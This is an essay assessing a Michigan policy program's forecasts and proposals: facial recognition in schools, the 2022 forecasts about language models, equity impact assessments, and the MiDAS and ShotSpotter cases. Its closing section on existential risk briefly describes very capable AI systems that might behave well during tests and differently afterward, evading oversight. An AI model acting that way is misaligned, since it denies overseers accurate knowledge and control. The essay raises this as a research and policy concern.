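*Cameras in the Classroom* (Galligan, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2020) focused on facial recognition in schools because few schools had the technology yet and because children are especially vulnerable. A facial recognition system finds a face in a camera image, measures features such as the distance between the eyes, converts the measurements into numbers, and looks for a match among stored faces. A phone compares its user with one stored face, but a school looking for intruders must compare everyone who passes the camera with a database of faces.

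A facial recognition system can match the wrong person or miss the right one, and past a certain point an operator can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. School shootings are so rare that if a system wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, a school of 1,000 would have about one false alarm a day and might never see a real attacker.

The team used eleven analogies, including metal detectors, airport security, breathalyzers and police stop-and-frisk searches. The closest was closed-circuit television in British secondary schools. Schools installed the cameras for security but came to use them mostly to monitor behavior. Students reported that their clothes affected how likely they were to be disciplined, and some avoided the areas the cameras covered. Galligan and her colleagues inferred that schools would also extend facial recognition from detecting intruders to monitoring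 student conduct. They used Aadhaar, India's national identity system, as an analogy for how the technology might exclude students. Aadhaar relies on fingerprints, eye scans and photographs, and manual laborers with worn fingerprints have lost access to food rations. Similarly, a student whom the camera fails to recognize might be marked absent or refused lunch.

The team used these cases to forecast five effects: more racism, constant surveillance that students come to see as normal, a narrower idea of what makes a student acceptable, a market in student data, and lasting dependence on an inaccurate tool. They recommended a ban or, failing that, a national moratorium of about five years while a committee wrote rules. Teachers, parents and high school students would sit on the committee, and the companies would only testify. The team also recommended that schools adopting the technology anyway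 never use it to police behavior and delete student data every year.

The forecast about racism rested partly on tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2019. Some of the 189 algorithms it examined were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. But the institute also found highly accurate algorithms with no detectable racial gap in false matches when they searched a database. A one-page summary from the University of Michigan (2021) still said it was "impossible to achieve high levels of accuracy with this technology". That was already wrong for good photographs, on which the best algorithm's error rate had fallen from about 4 percent in 2014 to 0.08 percent in 2020, though children in hallway footage are harder to identify.

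Galligan and colleagues argue more convincingly in the full report that perfect accuracy could make the technology more damaging, because a flawless system would track every student and catch every small infraction. If that is right, better algorithms would not solve the problem. The case for a ban then depends on whether the gain in safety is worth the surveillance, and nobody had shown that the technology made schools much safer.

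### What New York did

New York was already acting when the Michigan study appeared. The Lockport school district, near Buffalo, had switched on a facial recognition system in January 2020, and parents went to court over it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY bans facial recognition in schools*. Kavanagh, the bill's Senate sponsor, announced on July 22 that the legislature had passed a moratorium (*Kavanagh, Wallace Announce Passage of Bill Requiring Moratorium on Facial Recognition Technology*, 2020). Common Dreams (2020) reported the study's release on August 10, so the study cannot have prompted the vote. It may have helped afterward, since Governor Andrew Cuomo did not sign the bill until December 22 (Kavanagh, *Governor Cuomo Signs Legislation Suspending Use and Directing Study of Facial Recognition*, 2020), and Student Privacy Compass' *New York Hits Pause on Biometric Technology in Schools*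 mentions the study in its account of the new law.

Parthasarathy's later essays credit the legislature with New York's ban, but official records show two separate decisions. The legislature suspended nearly all biometric technology in schools, including fingerprint and voice recognition, until at least July 2022, and ordered a study. Akinyemi (2021), the education department's chief privacy officer, told schools already using such systems to stop immediately. Betty Rosa, the state education commissioner, then banned facial recognition in an order issued on September 27, 2023 (New York State Education Department, 2023). The ban lasts until a commissioner decides otherwise, but the order lets schools make their own decisions about other biometric tools. The Security Industry Association could therefore describe the order as a relaxation in *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12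 Schools* (2023).

Rosa's reasons overlap with the Michigan findings. She cited potentially higher error rates for people of color, women, children and transgender people, and schools' ability to use the technology without parental consent. She also noted that there was little information about real cases in which it had helped prevent violence. The order does not mention the Michigan study. It also makes the study's forecasts harder to test, because no one can now observe whether New York schools would have used the cameras to monitor student behavior.

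### Six forecasts about language models

*What's in the Chatterbox?* (Okerlund, Klasky and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to a harder subject, language models. Its seven authors included Parthasarathy, several students and a postdoctoral researcher. They began work in May 2021 and published in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most people had never heard of language models at the time. The leading model they discussed was OpenAI's GPT-3, which outside developers had to apply to use. After studying dozens of cases, the team made six broad forecasts.

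| Forecast | Some of the analogies | What the team expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environmental injustice | Urban highways, oil pipelines | Data centers displace poor residents and strain water and power supplies, and governments suppress protest |
| Thirst for data | DNA databases that expose relatives who never consented | People lose control of their text and grow wary of sharing information, while developers exploit marginalized communities for text they lack |
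| Rapid normalization | Early cars, Boeing's 737 MAX | Developers promise empowerment, work their models into trusted institutions and blame users for errors |
| Reinforced inequality | The spirometer, cochlear implants | Biased advice looks objective, and English becomes more dominant |
| Reorganized labor and expertise | Genetic counselors, supermarket cashiers | Machines take routine tasks, people keep the difficult ones, and workers resist |
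| Social fragmentation | Cable news, plagiarism detectors | People get information tailored to their views and stop trusting that others wrote their own work |

The highway analogy refers to the mid-twentieth century, when American city planners used federal money to clear areas they considered blighted. These were mostly Black and immigrant neighborhoods that banks and governments had long deprived of investment. The new roads served white suburban commuters and displaced about 32,400 families a year in the early 1960s. Okerlund and her colleagues reasoned that LLMs would need many more data centers, that companies would look for cheap land, and that poor people would again lose their homes.

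The last step is the weak one. A highway has to cross a city in a continuous line, and the government can force owners to sell, but a data center can go in a field or an old factory, wherever there is enough power. The team itself listed power grids, water and transport among the things companies look for in a site.

The spirometer analogy is closer because the old technology's error could pass directly into the new one. A spirometer measures how much air a person's lungs can move. White slaveholders used early versions to argue that Black people had inferior lungs, ignoring the effects of forced labor and abuse. The supposed difference later became part of the device's software, so a low reading could count as normal for a Black patient. In 1999 an insulation manufacturer relied on it to demand that Black workers show worse lung function than white workers before receiving compensation for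 asbestos disease. If medical texts contain this assumption, the team argued, an LLM trained on them will repeat it in its advice.

### The recommendations

The team made twelve policy recommendations, chiefly that a US agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, should evaluate and approve LLMs. The agency would examine how developers gathered their training text, how diverse that text was, and how well the model performed for marginalized communities. Developers would have to label all output, open their training text to regulators and answer public complaints in writing. Apps would face stricter review where mistakes do more harm, as in medicine or criminal justice. Environmental assessments of new data centers would have to cover local electricity prices and effects on marginalized communities. To deal with lost jobs, the team proposed retraining, a guaranteed basic income and universal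 health care, proposals that go well beyond what the analogies could establish.

A separate code of conduct recommended that developers maintain existing models before building new ones, publish their training text, and let authors withdraw their work. It also recommended that they fund low-income communities to build their own models, and that they design each model for a specific purpose. General-purpose models instead became the industry's standard product. The code's advice rested on a low estimate of what LLMs could do. It advised developers not to treat them as a source of intelligence because, according to the code, whatever a model "knows" about the world is "coincidental".

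### Data centers since 2022

The forecast of heavy resource use has held up. The team said data centers used about 2 percent of US electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated 4.4 percent for 2023 and projected 6.7 to 12 percent for 2028. Higher bills have followed in some places. In the grid region that runs from New Jersey to Illinois, the independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of one power auction to data centers.

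The effect of water use depends more on location. The team compared the 360,000 gallons a data center uses in a day with the 5 billion gallons Ann Arbor uses in a year. Over a year, the data center uses about 131 million gallons, less than 3 percent of the city's total. The same demand could be serious in a small, dry town.

Data centers have not displaced people on the scale that highways did. The largest cluster of data centers in the country is in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the highest median household income of any US county. But the team was right that some of the harm would fall on marginalized communities. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data center in a former appliance factory in Memphis, near historically Black neighborhoods, and ran gas turbines there without air permits. The data center did not displace residents, but it exposed them to another source of pollution.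 These two examples are not enough to show whether poor communities across the country bear more than their share of the harm.

The team was most clearly wrong about protest. It expected local objections to data centers to have little effect because the US government would designate the centers as critical infrastructure, as Australia had, and authorities would treat protesters as criminals, as some states had done with opponents of oil pipelines. Britain did give data centers that status in 2024. In the United States, however, opposition became a winning political cause. After the November 2026 elections, Marwick (2026) wrote in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* that ballot initiatives to curb data centers had "overwhelmingly passed" around the country. The winning candidates for governor of Texas and for a Senate seat in South Carolina had both campaigned for a data center moratorium.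 Pipelines were a poor guide, perhaps because data centers raise electricity bills for voters who live far from the sites.

### Adoption, data and control

Normalization came even faster than the team expected. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within about two months of its release, and OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025. The team thought most people would encounter LLMs through specialized apps and trusted institutions, but the public took up a general chatbot directly. Developers have also blamed users, as the team predicted. When the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI, the company responded in November 2025 by citing his "misuse" of ChatGPT. Yet leading developers also publish long accounts of their models' failures, which fits the forecast less well.

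The demand for data was real, and the team underestimated it in one respect, because they thought developers were gathering text carefully enough to stay within copyright law. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The team also expected academic publishers to keep their journals from the large AI companies, but Taylor & Francis's owner sold Microsoft access in 2024. People so far show little sign of having become reluctant to share personal information, since so many confide in chatbots.

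The team's forecast about who would control LLMs was partly right. They argued that only a few large companies could afford to build LLMs and that even open projects would reflect those companies' priorities. A few wealthy developers still build the strongest models. But anyone can now download capable "open-weight" models, whose developers release the trained parameters, and many of the best come from Chinese companies. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the most advanced models by about three months on average. A community group can therefore adapt a strong model without a large company's permission, which the team thought unlikely, though it usually still cannot inspect the training text.

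### Language, bias and work

The team's worst forecast was about translation. They doubted that LLMs would translate well even between English and Chinese, and expected scientists to try them, find the results full of errors and stop. At an international translation competition in 2024, human judges ranked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet first or joint first in nine of eleven language pairs, which included Hindi, Icelandic and Ukrainian. The team was closer to right about languages with little digital text. Nathaniel Robinson and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT did worse than a conventional translation system in 84 percent of the 204 languages they tested. That result is old for this field, but it fits the team's prediction that LLMs would do worse in languages with less available text. The team also predicted that LLMs would hasten the death of small languages, which will take decades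 to check.

The forecast about bias was much more accurate. In 2023 Jesutofunmi Omiye and colleagues put medical questions to four leading chatbots, including one about how to calculate a Black man's lung capacity. All four gave answers based on discredited racial assumptions, almost exactly as the spirometer analogy implied. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that language models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, even if the models described Black people favorably when asked directly. These errors need not be permanent. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended dropping race from lung-function scores, so models can learn the correction from newer medical texts.

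The evidence on jobs is mixed. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in US payroll data that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no measurable effect on earnings or hours. Parthasarathy's team had expected LLMs to change most occupations more than replace them, with machines taking over routine work, as when home genetic tests left counselors with the complicated cases. The American result fits this, since beginners often do the routine work, but it leaves open how they would learn to do the rest. The team's forecast that unions would lead the resistance came true within about a year, when Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on studios' use of AI. Its prediction that LLMs would eliminate content moderation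 as a job has not come true, although some companies have cut moderators.

The contest between cheating and detection that the team foresaw soon began in schools, and the detectors were unfair to non-native English speakers. Weixin Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 percent of these speakers' English essays as AI-written. The team's wider claim, that LLMs would destroy shared facts by telling people what they want to hear, is unproven. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that talking with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted at least two months. But the researchers had told the model to argue against the theory, and a chatbot designed to please its users might strengthen the belief instead.

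### Choosing the analogies

The team predicted how companies, unions and schools would behave better than it predicted what the models would be able to do. One would expect this from the method, since companies have had reasons to deflect blame for a century, but no earlier machine's abilities grew as quickly with size and training. The team knew that new models might bring abilities "difficult or impossible to predict", but it still assumed that systems trained on old text would mostly reproduce the past. In May 2025, however, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which pairs language models with an automatic checker, found a way to multiply certain 4×4 matrices in 48 steps, improving on a method from 1969.

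The choice of cases is a more general problem. One of the two groups of analogies consists of technologies with effects that critics already expect from LLMs, such as racial bias and heavy energy use. Researchers can learn from such cases how a harm develops but not how likely it is, because they chose the cases for having it. They did include some benefits, such as the printing press breaking the Catholic clergy's monopoly on the Bible and AIDS activists teaching themselves enough science to change drug trials. But they did not include a set of technologies that people feared and that turned out to be mostly harmless. A fairer test would be to choose cases that resemble LLMs in function, before looking at the outcomes, and then count how many caused the harm in question.

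The forecasts are also hard to score. They include no probabilities and few dates, and some predict opposing effects, such as LLMs both empowering and alienating outsiders. Both can happen to different people, but a policymaker needs to know which effect will be larger. Vague forecasts can also lead to the wrong remedies. An agency that had relied on the highway analogy might have prepared for evictions in cities, when residents of Memphis needed someone to enforce the air permits.

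## Recommendations for designing and regulating AI, from 2023

Since 2023 Parthasarathy has turned from forecasting the harms of AI to proposing ways to prevent them. She set out her proposals in *Bringing Power In*, written with Jared Katzman, a doctoral student at Michigan's School of Information, and they published a shorter version in *Issues in Science and Technology* (2024). They argue that most efforts to make AI fairer leave a few technology companies with the power to decide what counts as an equity problem. The companies then favor solutions they can carry out themselves, such as better data. The companies also fund some of their critics. Parthasarathy and Katzman cite a finding that industry funds 58 percent of researchers on "ethical tech", although the study covered only four universities.

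### Four kinds of remedy

Parthasarathy and Katzman sort existing remedies into technical, organizational, legal and civic ones, and propose a stronger version of each.

| Remedy | How it has fallen short | Their stronger version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | To make facial recognition work better on dark skin, a Google contractor paid homeless Black men in Atlanta a few dollars each and scanned their faces without informed consent | Ask a community which problem it wants solved, and work with it throughout the design |
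| Organizational | Google parted with the two leaders of its ethical AI team after a dispute over a critical paper | Equity teams that report to the chief executive, with long-term funding and whistleblower protection |
| Legal | New York City requires yearly bias audits of hiring software but does not properly define an audit | Assessments that cover social effects as well as accuracy |
| Civic | Small nonprofits chase one technology after another and have no part in the decisions | Give participants real decisions, as when a committee of disabled people chose the first grantees of a fund for disability and technology |

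Technical fixes have achieved more than the table suggests. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial systems for guessing a person's sex from a photograph did worst on darker-skinned women. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test about a year later, Microsoft's error rate for these women had fallen from 21 percent to under 2 percent. Amazon's system, which the first study had not named, got 31 percent of them wrong. Public criticism was enough to produce a real improvement. Parthasarathy and Katzman are more convincing when they extend the school study's point about accurate surveillance to public housing, where some cities have used facial recognition cameras to police residents, many of them Black.

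The Google case is more disputed than *Bringing Power In* suggests. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team and helped write a paper on the environmental costs and biases of LLMs. In Parthasarathy and Katzman's account, Google tried to suppress the paper and fired them when they refused. Google said that Gebru had resigned in December 2020, after setting conditions for staying, and that it dismissed Mitchell two months later for moving confidential files out of the company. The shorter essay more cautiously reports only that Gebru "says she was fired". In either version, Google controlled whether its own ethics researchers could publish criticism of its products. A direct line to the chief executive would not change that, because the chief executive has the same interest in protecting the products. Whistleblower protection looks more useful because a court can enforce it.

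Their doubts about the New York City law have proved right. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found that only 18 had posted an audit. The law lets employers decide whether it covers their software.

### The air monitors in Pittsburgh

Their model of community-led design comes from Pittsburgh, where about 70,000 people lived near the Shenango plant, which made coke, a fuel for steelmaking. Residents could smell the pollution but struggled to tell regulators exactly when a leak had happened or show where it came from. In January 2015 computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University began working with a residents' group.

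Hsu, Dille and colleagues (2018) describe three rounds of design in *Community-Empowered Air Quality Monitoring System*. The team first put a camera in a volunteer's home to photograph the plant every five seconds. Residents shared screenshots but found that a still image could not show how long the smoke lasted. The team then added a tool for making short animations, residents' ratings of bad smells, and the government's air readings. Those readings came only once an hour, so the third version included six sensors that reported every minute. It also had a wind map and software that found smoke automatically. A resident who noticed a smell could now match it to a plume, a wind direction and a rise in particles.

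In November 2015 the group projected hundreds of animations at a meeting with county officials and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A senior EPA official called what the video showed "totally unacceptable". The next month the plant's owner, DTE Energy, announced that it would close.

Parthasarathy and Katzman write that the residents used the data to trigger government action, and that the EPA agreed to review the plant's compliance before the closure. The original paper supports only a weaker claim, that the EPA agreed to continue a review under a 2012 settlement. DTE Energy Services (2015) blamed the closure on a sharp downturn in the steel industry. Aupperlee reported in *DTE will shut down Shenango coke plant near Pittsburgh in mid-January* that the plant's main customer was shutting the furnace that used its coke, and according to WESA the number of buyers had dropped from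 six in 2012 to none. A month before announcing the closure, DTE still planned to invest $41 million. The loss of the last customer explains that reversal better than the meeting does. Two of the 18 people who completed the researchers' survey believed the images had tipped the balance, but Hsu and colleagues warn that it is hard to prove what causes a policy change.

The project gave residents evidence that officials took seriously, and the people surveyed felt more confident that they could improve the air. Later research suggests the residents were right about the danger. Wuyue Yu and George Thurston found in 2023 that emergency visits for heart disease among people living nearby fell by 42 percent immediately after the plant closed.

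### Gunshot detection in Detroit

Parthasarathy's program has tried the civic remedy itself, through an initiative that does research for local organizations. One of them, We the People Michigan, opposed Detroit's use of ShotSpotter, a network of sensors that detects gunfire and alerts the police to its location. In a 2022 brief, *Acoustic Gunshot Detection Systems*, the program raised concerns about the technology's accuracy, effectiveness, cost and bias, and offered policy options ranging from community oversight to a ban. We the People Michigan adapted the brief into a two-page flyer, which it used to urge the city council to end the contract.

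Both 2024 papers present this as a success for the partnership, but neither mentions that the council voted 5-4 in October 2022 for a $7 million expansion. The campaign did get the city to use its own money instead of federal pandemic aid, according to BridgeDetroit (2022). Residents and legal groups also sued, and in October 2025 the Michigan Court of Appeals ruled that Detroit had repeatedly broken its own surveillance ordinance by failing to post a required report on the technology before public hearings. The judges did not void the contracts and left the consequences to a lower court, BridgeDetroit reported.

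When the contract came up for renewal, the program argued against it in *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims* (2026). Its best evidence was a new study by Dawson Kinsman and colleagues, who found that ShotSpotter had no meaningful effect on police response times in Detroit or on arrests for shootings. They also estimated that the system cut gunshot-related 911 calls by 42 percent, though calls began to rise again the following year. The program plausibly infers that residents had stopped reporting gunfire, but call counts don't measure how often the sensors caught shots that nobody reported. The program also treats a Chicago finding, that 89 percent of alerts led police to no gun crime, as evidence of false alarms. Gunfire doesn't always leave a trace, so the true false-alarm rate may be lower.

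According to the brief, only two of nearly 6,000 alerts led to an arrest. BridgeDetroit (2026) reports that the police chief has given both 78 and 256 as the number of arrests for 2025, and that it could not get the department to clarify.

WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026) reports that the council renewed the contract in June 2026, again by 5-4, for $2.1 million. The extension lasts nine months, while the police consider other vendors. The program has now lost two close votes. Its research may have helped make them close, but nobody has measured its influence.

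### Assessment before release

For AI that companies develop without such partnerships, Parthasarathy and Katzman want regulators to require an equity impact assessment before release, as Parthasarathy had earlier proposed for grants and patents. Assessors would audit the data and algorithms to see whether the output might harm marginalized communities. They would also study the setting, including who will use the system, what training those users have, and whether even an accurate system would deepen an existing injustice. Social scientists, lawyers and paid volunteers from the affected communities would take part. Governments would prohibit technologies that disproportionately harm marginalized communities.

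Their model is the 1970 American environmental law that requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects. An agency that finds harm under that law can still go ahead with the project, so the ban would need its own legal standard. "Disproportionate harm" is a difficult standard because, read literally, it would have prohibited the pulse oximeter, which helps doctors treat Black patients despite its bias. A workable rule would have to compare a technology with what people would use without it.

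Reviews under the environmental model can be slow. In 2020 the White House found that full environmental impact statements had taken four and a half years on average, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. Parthasarathy and Katzman accept that community-led design "may be slower and harder to scale" but do not say how long an assessment should take. They note that the environmental law reserves its most extensive reviews for riskier projects. Canada's federal government already takes a similar approach to automated decisions, with officials answering a standard questionnaire whose score determines which safeguards apply. Parthasarathy and Katzman consider such questionnaires too technical, but officials could use a short one to decide which systems need the full study.

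No US federal law requires a private company to assess whom an AI system might harm before releasing it. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Parthasarathy and Katzman had welcomed as a start. His administration kept a requirement that federal agencies assess "high-impact" AI before using it. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that also covered private companies, but postponed it before it took effect. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99-1 against a proposed ban on state AI regulation. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

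The European Union's AI Act comes closer. It bans a few uses outright and requires public bodies to identify, before using a high-risk system, the groups it is likely to affect and the harm they might suffer. It does not require public bodies to consult or pay those groups. The assessment requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so it may not apply until December 2027.

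### Michigan's fraud detector

Parthasarathy again argued for early assessment in May 2026, in her third column for *Science*, *"Sacrifice subjects" and a proposal for people-first technology regulation* (Parthasarathy, 2026). Juries in California and New Mexico had recently found social media companies liable for harming users. She welcomed the verdicts but called courts "at best, a partial solution" because lawsuits are expensive, start only after the damage is done, and help only people who can prove a direct injury.

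Her example is MiDAS, a system that Michigan introduced in 2013 to detect unemployment fraud. It wrongly accused about 40,000 people, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). Some lost their homes or went bankrupt. About 3,000 of the accused shared a $20 million settlement in 2024, nearly nine years after the case began, an average of less than $7,000 each.

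Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the often-quoted 93 percent error rate for MiDAS comes from a state review of some of the cases. The figure applies to decisions the system made without human involvement. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports a lower, though still significant, rate when staff had some part in the decision.

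Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press show that some of the agency's files became unreadable or disappeared after it moved them from a 30-year-old mainframe, and that MiDAS could not read documents claimants had faxed. One landscaping worker correctly reported quitting his job, but MiDAS accused him of fraud because it evidently lacked his report. Claimants alleged in a federal lawsuit that the system also treated failure to answer a questionnaire as evidence of fraud.

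Parthasarathy writes that a broad risk evaluation could have prevented all of the problems with MiDAS. A competent one would probably have caught the worst of them. Assessors could have tested the system on old cases that staff had already decided, which would have exposed the missing records. A former claimant could have told them that people stop checking their benefits account once they find work.

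But the agency also ignored the warnings it did get. Judges were throwing out fraud findings by April 2014, and that May the state's own consultants described the data problem in a report that mostly praised the system. The agency still let MiDAS decide cases without human review until August 2015. Meanwhile, its fund from penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year, according to the Wisconsin Law Review. An assessor would therefore have needed independence from the agency and the power to stop the system before or after launch. The MiDAS case also gives some reason to doubt Parthasarathy's low opinion of technical remedies, since readable data and a human check would have prevented most of the false accusations.

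Parthasarathy uses the term "sacrifice subjects" for people who are repeatedly harmed when technology develops without adequate governance. The term adapts "sacrifice zones", the writer Steve Lerner's name for places where poor people and people of color live with pollution from heavy industry and military bases. She argues that harms accumulate. A disabled person may depend on a device that its maker stops repairing, and then be rejected for a job by hiring software that misjudges disabled applicants. Regulators who examine each product separately will miss the combined harm. The column gives examples of such harms but no measure of how often they fall on the same people. New Jersey already makes regulators consider the existing pollution in a neighborhood before they allow more, but the people harmed by an algorithm do not all live in one place, so someone would have to identify them before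 a similar rule could be applied.

Parthasarathy offers France's health and safety agency, ANSES, as a partial model. She sits on its Scientific Council, so she is not a disinterested judge. ANSES brings in outside specialists to advise the government on subjects such as pesticides and workplace safety. In 2022 it set up a social science department, which reviews research and interviews the people affected. The agency has since asked farmers how to control bird flu without killing whole flocks, hoping to also protect their livelihoods. She reports that officials and companies have used a 2023 opinion on new genetic techniques, but does not name a decision that the opinion changed. She acknowledges that the approach is new, and her examples concern farming and food, so it is unclear how well it would work for software that changes every few months.

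### Who speaks for a community

All these proposals depend on finding people who can represent a marginalized community. In *Considering "Community"*, a reply published in Issues in Science and Technology, an assistant professor of data science and media studies at the University of Virginia agrees with Parthasarathy and Katzman's aims but calls "community" vague. The professor argues that anyone who uses the term should specify who belongs, who brings them together and on what conditions, and suggests student technology councils, which would have a say when a university buys software that monitors students. Most marginalized communities can't identify their members and elect representatives as easily as a student body can.

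In Pittsburgh, for example, the residents' mailing list had 83 members in an area of 70,000 people, and 17 of the 18 who completed the survey had a university degree. They were hardly typical of people with little say in decisions, though they may have represented their neighbors well because they breathed the same air.

In Detroit, residents' interests conflict. In *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate*, written for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, VerBruggen concludes that police appear to place the sensors where gun violence is worst. If so, the neighborhoods that get the extra policing are also the most exposed to shootings, and their residents can reasonably disagree about the system. We the People Michigan represents one side, but the council members who voted for ShotSpotter can also claim to speak for Detroit because its residents elected them.

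Parthasarathy and Katzman criticize companies for token participation, in which marginalized people are asked for advice but given no power over the result. They want participation tied to a decision. They also warn that their own proposals would place new burdens on these communities, who might face too many requests, too little pay or a role that is only for show. Communities "must always have the agency to say no", they write. But if a community refuses to take part, a regulator still has to decide whether to approve the product, and Parthasarathy and Katzman do not explain how it should do so.

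### Present harms and existential risk

Parthasarathy and Katzman also argue that talk of existential risk, the danger of AI wiping out humanity, has drowned out people who warn of bias and other present harms. They trace this talk to a letter that "the CEOs of major technology companies" signed in March 2023. They seem to have merged two documents. The March letter, from the Future of Life Institute, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Elon Musk signed it, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. In May, those three signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk. The March letter also covered present harms, including propaganda and job losses.

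Experiments since then have not found the effect they describe, at least on the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi showed people in the United States and Britain headlines about AI catastrophe, present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more than catastrophe throughout. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* gives the total sample as 10,800 and treats the result as an example of a general pattern in which different worries about AI reinforce each other. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public mobilization, but that concern rose when messages dealt with nearer harms such as lost jobs.

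But Parthasarathy and Katzman were writing about influence on policy, and a headline experiment cannot measure what legislators or funders do. Some evidence supports them. California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it would not generally protect someone in Gebru's position who reported bias. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias. However, Biden's 2023 order and the EU's AI Act both address discrimination as well as the dangers of the most powerful models, so governments can evidently do both, though they do not always choose to.

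Many safety researchers think the risk of losing control of AI needs its own remedies. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that developers do not yet know how to ensure that very capable systems pursue the goals people intend. Such a system might behave well during tests and differently afterward. Community expertise would do little to detect this, because the people affected might see nothing wrong until it was too late. Researchers would need better ways to inspect a model's reasoning, test it for dangerous abilities and keep it under control. Parthasarathy and Katzman worry that Biden's requirement to disclose safety tests would focus regulators on the technical side of AI, but the risk of losing control is mostly technical.

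Several of their proposals would still help. A regulator with the power to hold back a harmful hiring system could also hold back a model that failed a safety test, if it had staff who could run the test. It would have to act earlier, though, because a dangerous model could do damage inside the company before release. Whistleblower protection would cover warnings about both kinds of system if lawmakers wrote it broadly enough. Secure funding for internal critics would make it harder for a company to drop safety research when money is short, and nonprofits independent of the industry could check its claims about controlling AI as well as its claims about fairness. Community agenda-setting would help much less, although residents asked what they need from AI might not choose the most powerful systems.
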